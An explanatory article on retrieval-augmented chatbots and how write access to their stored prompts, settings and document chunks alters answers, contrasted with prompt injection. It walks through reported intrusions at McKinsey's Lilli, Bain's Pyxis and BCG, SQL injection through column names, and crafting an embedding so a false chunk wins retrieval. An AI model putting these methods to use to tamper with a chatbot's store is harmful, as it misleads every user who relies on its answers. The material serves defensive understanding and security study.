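# How write access to a chatbot's database changes what the chatbot says: prompt injection and data-layer compromise

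## How a retrieval-augmented chatbot is built from stored text

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from documents that were not part of its training. Software around the model searches a store of text for passages that match the user's question, then gives the model those passages along with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a finished model has no information about a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news. Training it further on such material is often impossible, because that requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which the owners of closed models do not give. Retrieval does not require this access because it changes only the model's input.

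Besides documents, a typical chatbot uses standing instructions from its operator, a set of settings and a record of past conversations, which the application usually also loads from storage. The databases and files that hold this text make up the data layer. Write access is the ability to add, edit or delete items there, whether by permission or through a flaw. Someone with write access can change the chatbot's answers without changing the model or the application's code.

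Take an invented company whose staff put questions about travel and expenses to a chatbot. The data layer of this expenses assistant holds four kinds of item:

| Stored item | In the expenses assistant | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | One row of text | The assistant's task, tone, rules and refusals |
| Settings | One row | Which model to call, which documents to search, how many passages to fetch |
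| Document passages | 20,000 rows | The company rules that the model can read |
| Saved conversations | One table | What the model can see of earlier exchanges |

An employee asks the assistant for the travel approval limit, the amount above which a trip needs a manager's consent. The correct answer is 500 euros, which appears in a travel policy passage among the 20,000. An attacker wants the assistant to answer 5,000 euros.

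### Preparing the documents

Most of the work on the documents happens before anyone asks a question. A program cuts each document into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as units. The simplest method is to cut after a fixed number of tokens (the words and word fragments in which language models process text), but this can split a statement across two chunks. If one chunk ends with "trips need a manager's approval above" and the next begins with "500 euros", neither chunk alone contains the answer to the employee's question.

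Overlapping the chunks is the usual remedy for sentences broken at a boundary. *Search Is Not Retrieval* (2025) uses windows of about 150 tokens that start roughly every 100 tokens, so a sentence broken at the end of one window has a good chance of appearing whole in the next. At that spacing, 20,000 chunks cover about two million tokens of company documents. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tries chunks of 80, 100, 120 and 140 tokens without overlap and checks for each size whether the correct answer is still there after the cutting, since no search can find a passage lost at this stage.

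A second model, the embedding model, then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The list has 384 numbers in *A Systems-Level Analysis*, and *Search Is Not Retrieval* gives 768 or 1,024 as typical. The store keeps metadata alongside the text and its embedding. In the company deployment that *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026) describes, each chunk's metadata includes at least the name of the source article and the chunk's position in it.

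So a chunk exists as both text and an embedding. The search compares only embeddings, and the chatbot then passes the text of the matching chunks to the language model without the embeddings.

### One question, from the chat box to the answer

When the employee presses "send", the application first reads the system-prompt row and the settings row. The system prompt is the operator's standing text, which the application puts before the user's message in every request. For the expenses assistant, the operator might use it to tell the model to answer company travel questions from the supplied passages, name the policy it relies on, and send tax questions to the finance department.

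Real system prompts can be much longer than that. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) examines 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them extracted or reconstructed by outsiders. Prompts for general chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. Prompts for narrow or embedded assistants, the group nearest to an expenses assistant, averaged 1,368, with a wide spread. A simple classifier assigned about 58% of the words to tools and protocol and about 5% to safety policy. It was right on only 35 of 48 test passages, so these shares are rough, but the gap is large enough to support the finding that system prompts resemble configuration files more than statements of values. It is helpful to think of the row in the expenses assistant the same way, as configuration written in English.

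Next comes the search. The application sends the question through the same embedding model that processed the chunks, which gives a list of numbers *q* of the same length as each chunk's list *c*. It then scores every chunk against the question, most commonly by cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q,c)=\frac{q\cdot c}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i^2}}$$

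Here *d* is the number of entries in each list. The score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, suppose *d* = 2 and the question is (3, 4). A chunk about travel approvals at (4, 3) scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and a chunk about the car park at (4, −3) scores (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0. Doubling the first chunk's numbers to (8, 6) leaves its score at 0.96, because the score depends only on direction.

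The application keeps the *k* chunks with the highest scores and drops the rest. This is top-k retrieval. Written as a rule, with *C* for the set of all chunks:

$$R_k(q)=\underset{S\subseteq C,\;|S|=k}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{c\in S}\text{sim}(q,c)$$

*A Systems-Level Analysis* tests values of *k* from 2 to 5. If the settings row of the expenses assistant has *k* = 5, the model reads only five of the 20,000 chunks for this question. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) treats this selection as the main decision in a RAG system, which seems right because the model can use only the chunks that are selected.

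Two properties of the rule matter for security. First, it ranks chunks, so a chunk only has to outscore the others, and the plain form of the rule returns five chunks even if none is a good match. Second, the score measures closeness of meaning and does not account for whether a passage is true, how old it is or who wrote it.

The application then adds any saved conversation, which it retrieves from a database. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so a follow-up such as "and for trips abroad?" makes sense only if the application sends the earlier exchange too.

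Finally, the application joins the system prompt, the five chunks, the history and the question into one text and sends it to the model. The model generates its answer from that text, using the sentence about 500 euros in one of the chunks. Tang and colleagues call joining the passages into the prompt the default way to supply evidence, because it works with any model that accepts a longer prompt. Other methods act inside the network or on its output probabilities, and one writes the documents into the weights.

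Many systems are more elaborate. They may combine embeddings with a keyword search, which does better on names and identifiers, or use another model to reorder the chunks before the final cut. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the language model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. The expenses assistant runs each step once in a fixed order, which Tang and colleagues consider the right default for simple questions over a well-indexed collection. An agentic version would use the same stores but query them more often.

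### What sits in the code and what sits in the store

The chatbot's code reads the rows, embeds the question, scores and sorts the rows, joins the text, and calls the language model. The similarity formula and the database connections are also part of the code. Changing any of this takes a programmer and a new release. The language model's weights are separate from this code and are often stored on another company's servers.

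The chatbot loads the four items in the table from the data layer while the employee waits. It has to load conversations this way because they do not exist until people have them, and retrieving documents at that moment is the purpose of RAG. Keeping the system prompt and the settings in the data layer is a choice, and many programmers write both into the code instead.

Convenience is one reason to keep a chatbot's prompt in a database rather than in its code. Langfuse, which provides software for managing prompts, observes that the people who improve a prompt are often product managers or subject experts, while engineers control releases. If the prompt is in the code, a two-minute change of wording has to wait for an engineer, a code review and a deployment, which can take hours or days. Langfuse has a commercial interest in this argument, but the complaint is plausible. With the prompt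 in a database, someone in finance can edit the row themselves if they want the expenses assistant to mention a new booking site. PostHog's *Prompt management*, the guide to a similar product, makes the same case and describes applications that fetch their prompts while running.

The other reason is scale. A platform may run many assistants on one code base, each with its own instructions, and storing the instructions as database rows means that a new assistant doesn't need a software release. Lilli, the internal platform of the consulting firm McKinsey, held 384,000 assistants according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, though the public record does not independently confirm the count.

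The invented assistant's layout is close to that of existing software. Open WebUI's *Open-WebUI Internal SQLite Database*, a community-written guide to version 0.5.11 of that open-source chat platform, lists 22 main tables in a single database file. The file holds system-wide configuration, model settings, prompt templates, knowledge-base entries, memories and chats, along with user accounts and permissions. It sits beside a folder named for the vector database, which stores embeddings.

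An edit to a stored prompt does not always take effect immediately, because applications often keep a temporary copy of the prompt to save time. Langfuse warns that the first few requests after an update may still use the old version. Once the copy expires, the new text applies to everyone without a restart, whether staff or an intruder made the edit. D'Angelo argues in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that where prompts, routing rules and retrieval settings are ordinary changeable data, write access to the database is enough to change how the model behaves, without deploying code.

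### One sequence of tokens

The model receives text from the separate stores as one sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, explains that chat models, like the language models underneath them, continue a sequence of tokens. The application typically supplies a list of messages, each with a role and some content. The common roles are "system" for directives about how the model should act, "user" for the person's messages and "assistant" for the model's own. A component called a chat template then turns the list into one long string, with special markers to show where each role begins.

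*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as a single continuous stream containing the system instructions, the user's questions, the dialogue so far, the retrieved content and the model's own reasoning. Labels in the stream are the only formal sign of who wrote what. Developers train models to give system text more authority than user text, but this ranking depends on those labels, which are also tokens in the stream. Ye and colleagues argue that the labels are a weak sign, since models rely more on how a passage sounds than on its label to determine where it came from.

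Even if the model obeyed every label perfectly, it could not tell who last edited a row, because the application assigns labels according to where the text was stored and nothing in the sequence records the editor. The application sends whatever is in the system-prompt row as "system", whether the operator wrote it last year or somebody else wrote it last night. Chunks get the label of whichever message the programmer chose to paste them into.

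Prompt injection is possible because there is no firm boundary inside the prompt between instructions and other content. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content and rely on a separation that the model does not enforce. An attacker can inject instructions directly, by typing them into the chat, or indirectly, by planting them in outside content that the chatbot will read. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

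A direct injection against the expenses assistant would be an employee's message telling it to quote a limit of 5,000 euros. An indirect injection might be a hidden line in a hotel invoice that an employee pastes into the chat. Both come from outside and leave the company's system prompt, settings and 20,000 chunks unchanged. In a data-layer compromise, the attacker changes one of those stored items, and the application loads the altered text as if it were the original.

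## How attackers gain write access to the store

To make the expenses assistant quote 5,000 euros, an attacker needs a way to change a stored row. Most known ways are older than chatbots: a web address that accepts requests from anyone, a carelessly built database query, a password in a public file, or an employee with more permissions than the job requires. The most detailed public account of such flaws giving access to a chatbot's prompts is about Lilli, McKinsey's internal platform. People still dispute that account, mainly how far the intruder's access went.

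### The break-in at McKinsey's Lilli

McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023. CodeWall reports that more than 70% of the firm uses it, sending over 500,000 prompts a month. Its design is similar to that of the expenses assistant, but on a larger scale. Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's chief technology and platform officer, told the technology news site The Stack in early 2025 that the firm had loaded all its knowledge into vector databases, also called vector stores. Lilli searched these by meaning and by keyword, reordered the results with another model, filtered them for relevance and wrote an answer that cited its sources.

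CodeWall sells automated security testing. Its founder, Paul Price, told the Financial Times that he is its only employee (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, 2026). On 28 February 2026, his AI agent, a language model that operates hacking tools by itself, began work on McKinsey's public systems without a password or inside knowledge. Price told The Stack that the job took two hours and cost $20 in model usage.

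The agent started with documentation that McKinsey had left open to the public. It described more than 200 of Lilli's endpoints, so the agent did not have to guess what existed. Endpoints are the addresses where a web application receives requests, and together they form its API (application programming interface). For example, when an employee presses "send" in the expenses assistant, the browser sends the question to an endpoint. Twenty-two of Lilli's documented endpoints did not require authentication (proof of who was calling), and one of those recorded users' searches in the database.

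That endpoint was vulnerable to SQL injection, a very old type of flaw. Applications use SQL to send commands to most databases, and an injection flaw lets an outsider add SQL to those commands. According to CodeWall, Lilli's code handled the values in each request safely but inserted the field names directly into the SQL. The agent noticed that the database's error messages repeated those names word for word. It sent fifteen rounds of altered requests, learning a little more about the query from each error, until it began to receive live data.

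ZAP, a widely used free scanner, did not find the flaw when CodeWall tried it. CodeWall reports that McKinsey's own scanners had also missed it in more than two years of operation. Edward Kiledjian's independent commentary on the case, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), offers a plausible reason: most testing tools try hostile values but don't change the field names.

### Why protecting the values did not protect the field names

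Suppose the expenses assistant logs its searches the same way. The browser sends the endpoint two fields, each with a name on the left and a value on the right:

```
{"question": "travel approval limit", "language": "en"}
```

The application turns this into an order to add a row to a table of searches:

```
INSERT INTO searches (question, language) VALUES (?, ?)
```

The question marks are placeholders for two values. The database parses the SQL statement before it fills them in, so if an employee types SQL into the chat box, the database stores it in the log as text and does not run it. Programmers call this parameterising the values.

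Column names cannot wait in the same way, because the database has to know which columns an order concerns before it can settle what the order means. A programmer who wants the request to determine the columns must write the names into the order itself:

```
INSERT INTO searches (question, NAME_FROM_REQUEST) VALUES (?, ?)
```

The database reads any text in that position as SQL. A normal browser sends "language", but an attacker can send longer text that ends the list of columns early and adds more SQL, changing the structure of the statement. The placeholders don't prevent this because they protect only the values that fill them. D'Angelo cites guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes web security standards, which makes the same point about table names, column names and sort order. The usual remedy is for the application to keep a fixed list of permitted names and reject any request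 that contains a different one.

### Reading other people's records

CodeWall reports that the agent also read individual employees' search histories by combining the injection with broken object-level authorization, which older texts call an insecure direct object reference (IDOR). An application with this flaw accepts a record's identifier and returns the record without checking that the caller may see it. DHInsights, a health technology publication, describes the agent as cycling through user IDs.

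In the expenses assistant, an employee might open saved conversation 1041, change the number in the request to 1042, and receive a colleague's conversation. A login does not prevent this because it only establishes who the employee is, and the assistant does not check which conversations that employee may open.

The flaw can also give write access, although CodeWall describes only reading. If an endpoint that saves changes lacks the same check, one user can overwrite another's conversation or the instructions of an assistant shared by a whole department. The attacker can do this without SQL, by logging in to an ordinary account and changing the ID number in the request.

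### What the agent could reach, what it read and what it changed

CodeWall published large counts for the data that lay open:

| Item | Reported count |
|---|---|
| Chat messages, in plain text | 46.5 million |
| Files | 728,000 |
| User accounts | 57,000 |
| Workspaces | 94,000 |
| Document chunks for retrieval | 3.68 million |
| Vector stores held with OpenAI | more than 266,000 |
| System prompts and model configurations | 95 |

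These are counts of what the agent could reach. CodeWall says it limited its access to the minimum needed to confirm each flaw, so by its own account it did not read 46.5 million messages. It did read some data, since it describes live data and a real employee identifier in the responses, but how much more it read is unclear. Kiledjian observes that the figures could be records the agent retrieved, row counts it inferred from metadata, or something in between.

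CodeWall reported 728,000 files, each with a direct download address, and said the filenames alone were sensitive. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the firm stored the files separately and that they were "never at risk". Both statements could be true if the database listed the filenames and the contents were stored elsewhere. Nobody has published evidence that the download addresses worked for an outsider.

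According to CodeWall's timeline, it emailed McKinsey's security team on 1 March, and the firm's chief information security officer replied on 2 March to ask for details. The same day, McKinsey closed the unauthenticated endpoints, took a development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. CodeWall published on 9 March. In a statement dated 11 March, McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed it "within hours". Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that this researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

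That wording covers only client information, not staff accounts, search histories, system prompts or document chunks, so it does not contradict CodeWall's claim to have reached those. It is evidence against wholesale copying, because consultants use Lilli to discuss client work, and an intruder who copied millions of messages would almost certainly have copied client information too.

No source reports a change to the prompts or to Lilli's answers. CodeWall claims only that an attacker "could have rewritten those prompts" through the same injection. Its agent may well have left stray rows in the search log, because the faulty endpoint was meant to add rows there.

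### What rewriting a prompt would have required

CodeWall describes the hypothetical attack as one UPDATE statement (the SQL command that changes existing rows) inside one web request. This would require two things to be true of Lilli that the published account does not establish.

One assumption is that the injection point permitted such a write. The faulty endpoint stored searches, so its SQL statement was presumably an INSERT, like the one above. An attacker who can alter an INSERT can usually make the database look up other data and reveal it, for instance in an error message. Changing a row in a different table is harder. It normally takes a separate UPDATE statement, which the database runs only if the application's connection accepts several statements in one call. Some connections do, but others refuse by default. A failed statement can still reveal data through its error message,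 but a prompt changes only if the statement runs to completion.

The database account would also have needed permission to update the table of prompts. An application logs in to its database through an account, and the database grants that account the right to read, add, update or delete separately for each table. An account used only to log searches needs only the right to add rows to one table, but many developers give the whole application a single account with every right because this is easier. CodeWall's agent apparently read from several tables through a search-logging endpoint, which suggests that the account had broad rights but doesn't show that it could change the prompts.

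CodeWall claims that it had "full read and write access to the entire production database". If that is literally true, it could have changed any data in the database. But "write access" could also mean the ability to add rows to the search log, which anyone who called the endpoint had by design. Without evidence of the account's permissions, readers cannot tell how much more CodeWall could write.

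CodeWall's account leaves some doubt about where the prompts were stored. It lists the 95 configurations among its agent's findings beyond the SQL injection, "across the wider attack surface", but a few paragraphs later places Lilli's system prompts in the same database as everything else. Later accounts left out this doubt. A security director quoted by The Stack wrote of "95 writable system prompts", and *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), an article from Wharton's Accountable AI Lab, repeats the phrase as a finding. CodeWall reports 95 configurations across 12 types of model, but does not give the number of prompts or report a test of whether any of them could be changed.

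### How good the evidence is

Kiledjian considers the chain of flaws technically sound and the vulnerability credible, partly because McKinsey acknowledged and fixed it. He objects to the evidence for its extent. CodeWall published no test requests, screenshots, or hashes (short fingerprints that would let others check a retrieved record), and nothing showing which privileges the agent held. He also finds the attack, at two hours and fifteen attempts, quick for this kind of injection, which usually extracts data piece by piece. He thinks verbose error messages could explain the speed, but CodeWall gives too little detail to tell.

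He also rejects CodeWall's statement that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". A change can leave a trace if the operator logs database changes or keeps old versions of the prompts, and CodeWall has not shown which of these, if any, McKinsey did. The statement is a fair warning about systems without such records, but it is too strong as a general rule.

Price told The Stack that his company followed McKinsey's disclosure policy, which it regards as authorisation, and that McKinsey's team read and amended the article before the two sides agreed on a publication date. If so, McKinsey could have removed plain falsehoods, but it may have had other priorities, and agreeing to publication is not the same as vouching for the article's numbers. Kiledjian doubts that the policy covered Lilli's production database at all. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two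 hours* (2026) calls the point debatable and adds that the hack also served as advertising for CodeWall's product.

The commercial motive is a reason to prefer the cautious reading where the account is ambiguous, though it does not make the account false. *Incident 1412*, in the AI Incident Database, is similarly cautious. It records that CodeWall "reported" read and write access, and that this "allegedly" exposed messages, files, accounts and prompts. D'Angelo also concludes that the public record supports the claimed type of bug but does not prove every row count or step. On balance, the flaw was real and serious, the agent could probably read a wide range of data, and its ability to rewrite prompts is plausible but undemonstrated.

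### Bain's Pyxis and BCG's data warehouse

A few weeks later, CodeWall described a break-in at Bain, another large consulting firm, that began with an exposed password. The target was Pyxis, a platform with an AI chatbot that part of Bain's private equity practice uses to assess companies, according to OODA Loop's *Bain & Co vulnerability exposed by hacker a month after McKinsey* (2026). CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that within 18 minutes the agent found a working username and password in JavaScript code that the website sends to every visitor's browser, where anyone can read it. The login seemed to belong to an account used by software rather than a person.

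Once logged in, the agent found an endpoint that accepted complete SQL statements. This removes one of the uncertainties in the Lilli case, because an attacker who can submit a complete statement does not have to alter an existing one. CodeWall reports that the account behind the endpoint had hundreds of permissions and roles, with read and write access across 11 databases. The exposed data included 9,989 conversations with the chatbot, some of them from clients' staff asking about competitors.

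The evidence about the prompt is weaker than the evidence about the databases. CodeWall says anyone with a login could read the chatbot's 18,621-character system prompt, because the application included it in each conversation's metadata. CodeWall does not say that the prompt was stored in any of the 11 databases or that an attacker could have changed it. Reading the prompt would still have helped an attacker, because it described the database's structure, and altering a table requires knowing the table and column names.

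Pyxis also shows how an attacker could keep access after the original flaw is fixed. CodeWall reports an endpoint that let the intruder create new accounts, and an activity log with 36,869 login tokens, each valid for 365 days. Such a token works in place of a password, so anyone who copied one could have logged in again even after Bain replaced the exposed password on 18 March, a day after CodeWall's first email. Bain completed its repairs on 19 March.

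Bain disputes part of this. Rankiteo's *Bain & Company and Boston Consulting Group* (2026), which summarizes Financial Times reporting, says the firm disputed CodeWall's description of the scope and said that Pyxis runs separately from its core client systems and holds no proprietary data. AI Directory's *Hacker says it accessed Bain Pyxis AI tool using public code*, which draws on the same newspaper, says Bain disagreed about both the nature of the platform and the size of the problem. Neither summary reports that Bain denied that the password was public or that the account had write access.

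CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* (2026) describes an endpoint at Boston Consulting Group that ran complete SQL statements for anyone who called it, without a login, under an account with full write privileges. The warehouse held workforce and market data but no chatbot prompts, so CodeWall warns instead that attackers could alter figures that consultants rely on. According to Rankiteo, BCG told reporters that the flaw affected only an isolated warehouse of anonymised, public data. CodeWall says it also found the names of BCG employees there.

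CodeWall, which sells security tests, produced all three reports, so they do not corroborate each other as three independent investigations would, though all three firms did repair something. If CodeWall describes the cases correctly, the software that answered web requests in each one had a database account with far more rights than it needed. An operator can reduce those rights without knowing which flaw an attacker will find next.

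### Databases without a password

Some operators leave the database open to the internet, so an attacker doesn't need a flaw in the application. In early 2026, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three databases without passwords or encryption that belonged to Sears Home Services, an American appliance repair business. According to Wharton's article, they held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from the company's customer chatbots and voice agents. The company secured the databases soon after Fowler reported them.

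The Sears case shows that visitors could read the transcripts, but Wharton's article does not mention whether they could also change them. That would depend on how the operator set up the database, since one without a password may still be read-only for visitors. Changing old transcripts would also probably not affect the chatbot unless the application feeds them back to the model.

An open vector database would be much more useful to an attacker, because the application reads from it for every question. In the Lilli case, CodeWall reports that 3.68 million chunks and 266,000 vector stores were exposed, but again reports no change to them. When an employee uploads a document, the embedding model computes the numbers that represent it, so the employee can influence them only through the wording. An attacker who can write rows directly can supply the text and the numbers separately.

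In the earlier two-number example, the question about the approval limit had the embedding (3, 4), and the genuine travel chunk at (4, 3) scored 0.96 against it. An attacker could store the sentence "trips need approval above 5,000 euros" with the embedding (3, 4), which scores (9 + 16) / (5 × 5) = 1, the highest possible score. The text would not need to be about travel, because the search compares only the embeddings. The attacker does need to guess well which questions people ask and which embedding model is in use.

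Attackers can also get in through weak passwords. OECD's *McDonald's AI Hiring Bot Exposes Millions of Applicants' Data* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, describes how security researchers used weak credentials to enter the system behind Olivia, the chatbot McDonald's uses to screen job applicants on the McHire platform. They could access the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. The entry does not report changes to Olivia's instructions.

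### Flaws in shared software

Lilli's flaw was in McKinsey's own platform, so it was gone once McKinsey fixed it. But when a flaw is in software that thousands of organisations install, each one stays vulnerable until it updates. Researchers and vendors publish such flaws under CVE numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Operators use these entries to learn what to repair, but attackers can also use them to learn which flaws to look for.

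D'Angelo cites CVE-2026-25544 as a sign that injection of the type CodeWall describes is realistic. The vulnerability is in Payload CMS, an open-source system for managing website content. Payload is not a chatbot platform, but a content system is a natural source of documents for a chatbot to index. If an attacker can alter a page there, the new text reaches the assistant the next time it refreshes its chunks, without anyone touching the chatbot's own database.

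Attackers can also gain write access through services connected to the database. *LeakyLooker*, from the security firm Tenable, describes nine vulnerabilities in Google's Looker Studio, a tool that builds reports from a company's data. Tenable found that an attacker could have run arbitrary SQL against other customers' databases, in some cases without any action by the victim, and could have stolen or modified data in services such as BigQuery and Google Sheets. Google has fixed all nine. None of the vulnerabilities involved a chatbot, but a company whose expenses assistant read travel limits from a connected spreadsheet would have been relying on Looker Studio's security as well as its own.

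The layout of the store determines how much an attacker can change by exploiting one flaw. Open WebUI's single database file is easy to install and back up, but an intruder who can overwrite it can change every kind of item it holds.

### Stolen keys and trusted staff

Attackers often gain write access with a valid key, without having to break anything. *Исследователи заглянули в тёмную сторону ИИ и увидели рабочий криминальный конвейер* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on AI infrastructure, describes how criminals have moved beyond finding exposed AI services and using their computers to mine cryptocurrency. According to the report, they now study how popular AI platforms work, extract keys from running processes and check which models those keys open. A running chatbot has to hold the key to its model and usually the key to its database too. An attacker who copies the database key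 can do anything the application's account can do, and the login looks normal.

Attackers can also reach a chatbot's store through the cloud account that holds it. Bureau of AI's *Hackers abused AntiFox AI pentesting tool to steal credentials* (2026) reports findings from the security firm Arctic Wolf about attackers who used an open-source AI tool to search compromised machines for passwords, then entered victims' resources on Amazon's cloud. Some first broke into web servers, while others already had credentials from elsewhere. Amazon said that its own services remained intact and that the credentials came from customers' compromised applications. The reported victims were not chatbot operators as such, but many chatbots keep their data in cloud accounts of this kind.

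Insiders already have the write access that outsiders must steal. Each additional employee who can edit stored prompts could misuse that access or have their password stolen by someone who will. An unauthorised edit can reach the public, as happened in May 2025 when somebody changed the prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok. Documents usually have even more editors, since anyone who contributes to a shared folder may be writing text that the assistant will later retrieve.

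### From adding a document to editing any table

These routes lead to very different amounts of power, and "write access" is too broad a term for all of them. The table ranks them by what their holder could do to the expenses assistant, from the least to the most:

| Access | What the holder could do | A likely way to get it |
|---|---|---|
| May add a document | Add a passage with the figure 5,000, which then competes with the genuine one | Ordinary upload rights |
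| May edit or delete documents | Change 500 to 5,000 in the genuine travel policy | An editor's login, or a missing authorization check |
| May write chunk rows directly | Choose a chunk's text, embedding and source name independently | A vector database without a password |
| May edit settings | Point the search at a different set of documents, or change how many chunks it returns | An administrator's login |
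| May edit the system prompt | Give the model a false rule for every question and every user | Prompt-editing rights, or an injection flaw with permission to update |
| May edit any table | All of the above, and change accounts, permissions and saved conversations | A database account with excessive rights |

This ranking is approximate. To change the answer to a single question, such as the travel limit, an attacker may do better by editing the genuine policy than by editing the system prompt, because the chatbot then receives the false figure under the right document name, with no passage contradicting it. The system prompt ranks higher because the application sends it with every request, whatever the search returns. Saved conversations are hard to rank because write access to one person's history affects that person, while write access to the whole table affects everyone whose earlier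 exchanges the application reloads.

Unlike intruders at the other levels, an intruder at the top level, who can edit any table, may also be able to edit the records of the intrusion if the operator keeps them in the same place. CodeWall reports that Pyxis kept its activity log in the database and that a login anyone could have copied from the website gave write access across 11 databases.

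## How data-layer compromise differs from injection through the prompt

Someone with none of these kinds of access can still use prompt injection to try to make the expenses assistant quote a limit of 5,000 euros. They can type an instruction into the chat or hide one in a hotel invoice that an employee uploads. An intruder with write access could instead edit the system-prompt row, adding a sentence that sets the limit at 5,000 euros.

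All of these attacks put the same number in front of the model, but they differ in nearly everything else:

| | Typed message | Instruction hidden in an uploaded invoice | Edited system-prompt row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority the text carries | The user's | None, if the application marks the invoice as outside content | The operator's |
| Who gets the false answer | The employee who typed it | The employee who uploaded the invoice | Everyone who asks about the limit |
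| How long it lasts | That conversation | That conversation | Until somebody restores the row |
| What the user can see | The whole message | The invoice, but not the hidden line | Only the answer |
| What removes it | A new chat | A new chat without the invoice | The approved text, once the intruder can no longer write to the row |

The typed message does little harm here because the employee who writes it deceives only themselves. Typed injections matter more when a chatbot can commit its operator to something. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who orders a car dealer's chatbot to sell a car for one dollar. The table describes a chatbot that carries nothing over between chats. If the chatbot saves memories, an injected instruction can remain after the conversation ends.

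### Training models to rank their instructions

Companies that build language models try to stop typed and hidden instructions by training the models to rank text by its source. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI set out this idea in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), where they compared the models of the time to a computer that runs a stranger's program with the full powers of the operating system. Their ranking puts the application developer's system message first, followed by the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, and text from tools such as web search.

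The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. A chatbot that sells cars should answer in Spanish if a user asks it to, because it can still sell cars in Spanish. It should ignore a user's request to become a gardening helper, or refuse if it can't continue.

Wallace and colleagues built separate training examples for compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels of priority, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. They also trained a second model to write injections that fooled the first, hid these in search results, and trained the first model to answer as if they were absent. For simplicity, they treated every instruction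 on a web page as conflicting.

They then compared a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on these examples with one trained the same way without them. Robustness rose by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack not included in the training. Writing the ranking into the system message without training the model on it was much less effective. The trained model also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now an old model, so these figures matter mainly as the first evidence that a model can learn such a ranking.

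OpenAI soon made the ranking part of its published rules. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first edition of May 2024, gives the order as platform, developer, user, tool. The October 2025 edition has more levels:

| Level | Where the instruction comes from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec, which no message can override |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or messages it adds |
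| Developer | The company that builds the application |
| User | The person chatting |
| Guideline | Defaults that context alone can override |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages |

Wallace and colleagues used "system" for the application developer's instructions, but OpenAI now reserves the word for its own. A company's standing instructions, which most programmers still call the system prompt, rank as developer instructions. So for a model that follows these rules, the row in the expenses assistant has developer authority.

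OpenAI published another edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes the same basic order, in which OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users steer within both. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", though the new text now lists manipulation by third parties among the main risks. OpenAI says that its current models do not yet fully reflect these rules, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026).

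### Why the same training makes a model obey the edited row

Under these rules, the typed message has the user's authority, and the model should ignore it because it contradicts the operator's instruction to answer from the supplied passages. The hidden line in the invoice has no authority, so the model should ignore it too, unless someone with authority has told it to follow the invoice. But the sentence in the edited row has developer authority, and OpenAI tells its models to obey developers unless a root or system instruction overrides them. No such instruction concerns travel approvals, so a model that gives the limit as 5,000 euros is doing what OpenAI trained it to do.

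Wallace and colleagues assumed that only the application developer can provide system messages. The assumption holds for people who use the chat window but fails once an intruder can write to the database.

Models would probably favour the edited row even without special training. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that language models learn to follow the system prompt from huge numbers of recorded conversations in which the assistant nearly always does so. The paper cites attacks that forge role labels inside tool output or retrieved passages to make the text look more privileged. An intruder who edits the system-prompt row does not need to forge a label, because the application attaches the genuine one.

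Better training can even make the edited row harder to correct from the chat. Suppose an employee objects that the real limit is 500 euros. Under the ranking, this counts as a user contradicting a developer, just as a typed injection would. The chunk with the correct figure may still reach the model, and the model might point out the discrepancy. But the intruder can add a sentence telling the model to treat the documents as out of date.

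*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a five-level instruction hierarchy and compares it to the older security principle of "no write up", under which a less trusted source must not alter anything at a more trusted level. Training is meant to enforce this principle within the prompt, but the intruder violates it in the database, before the model receives any text.

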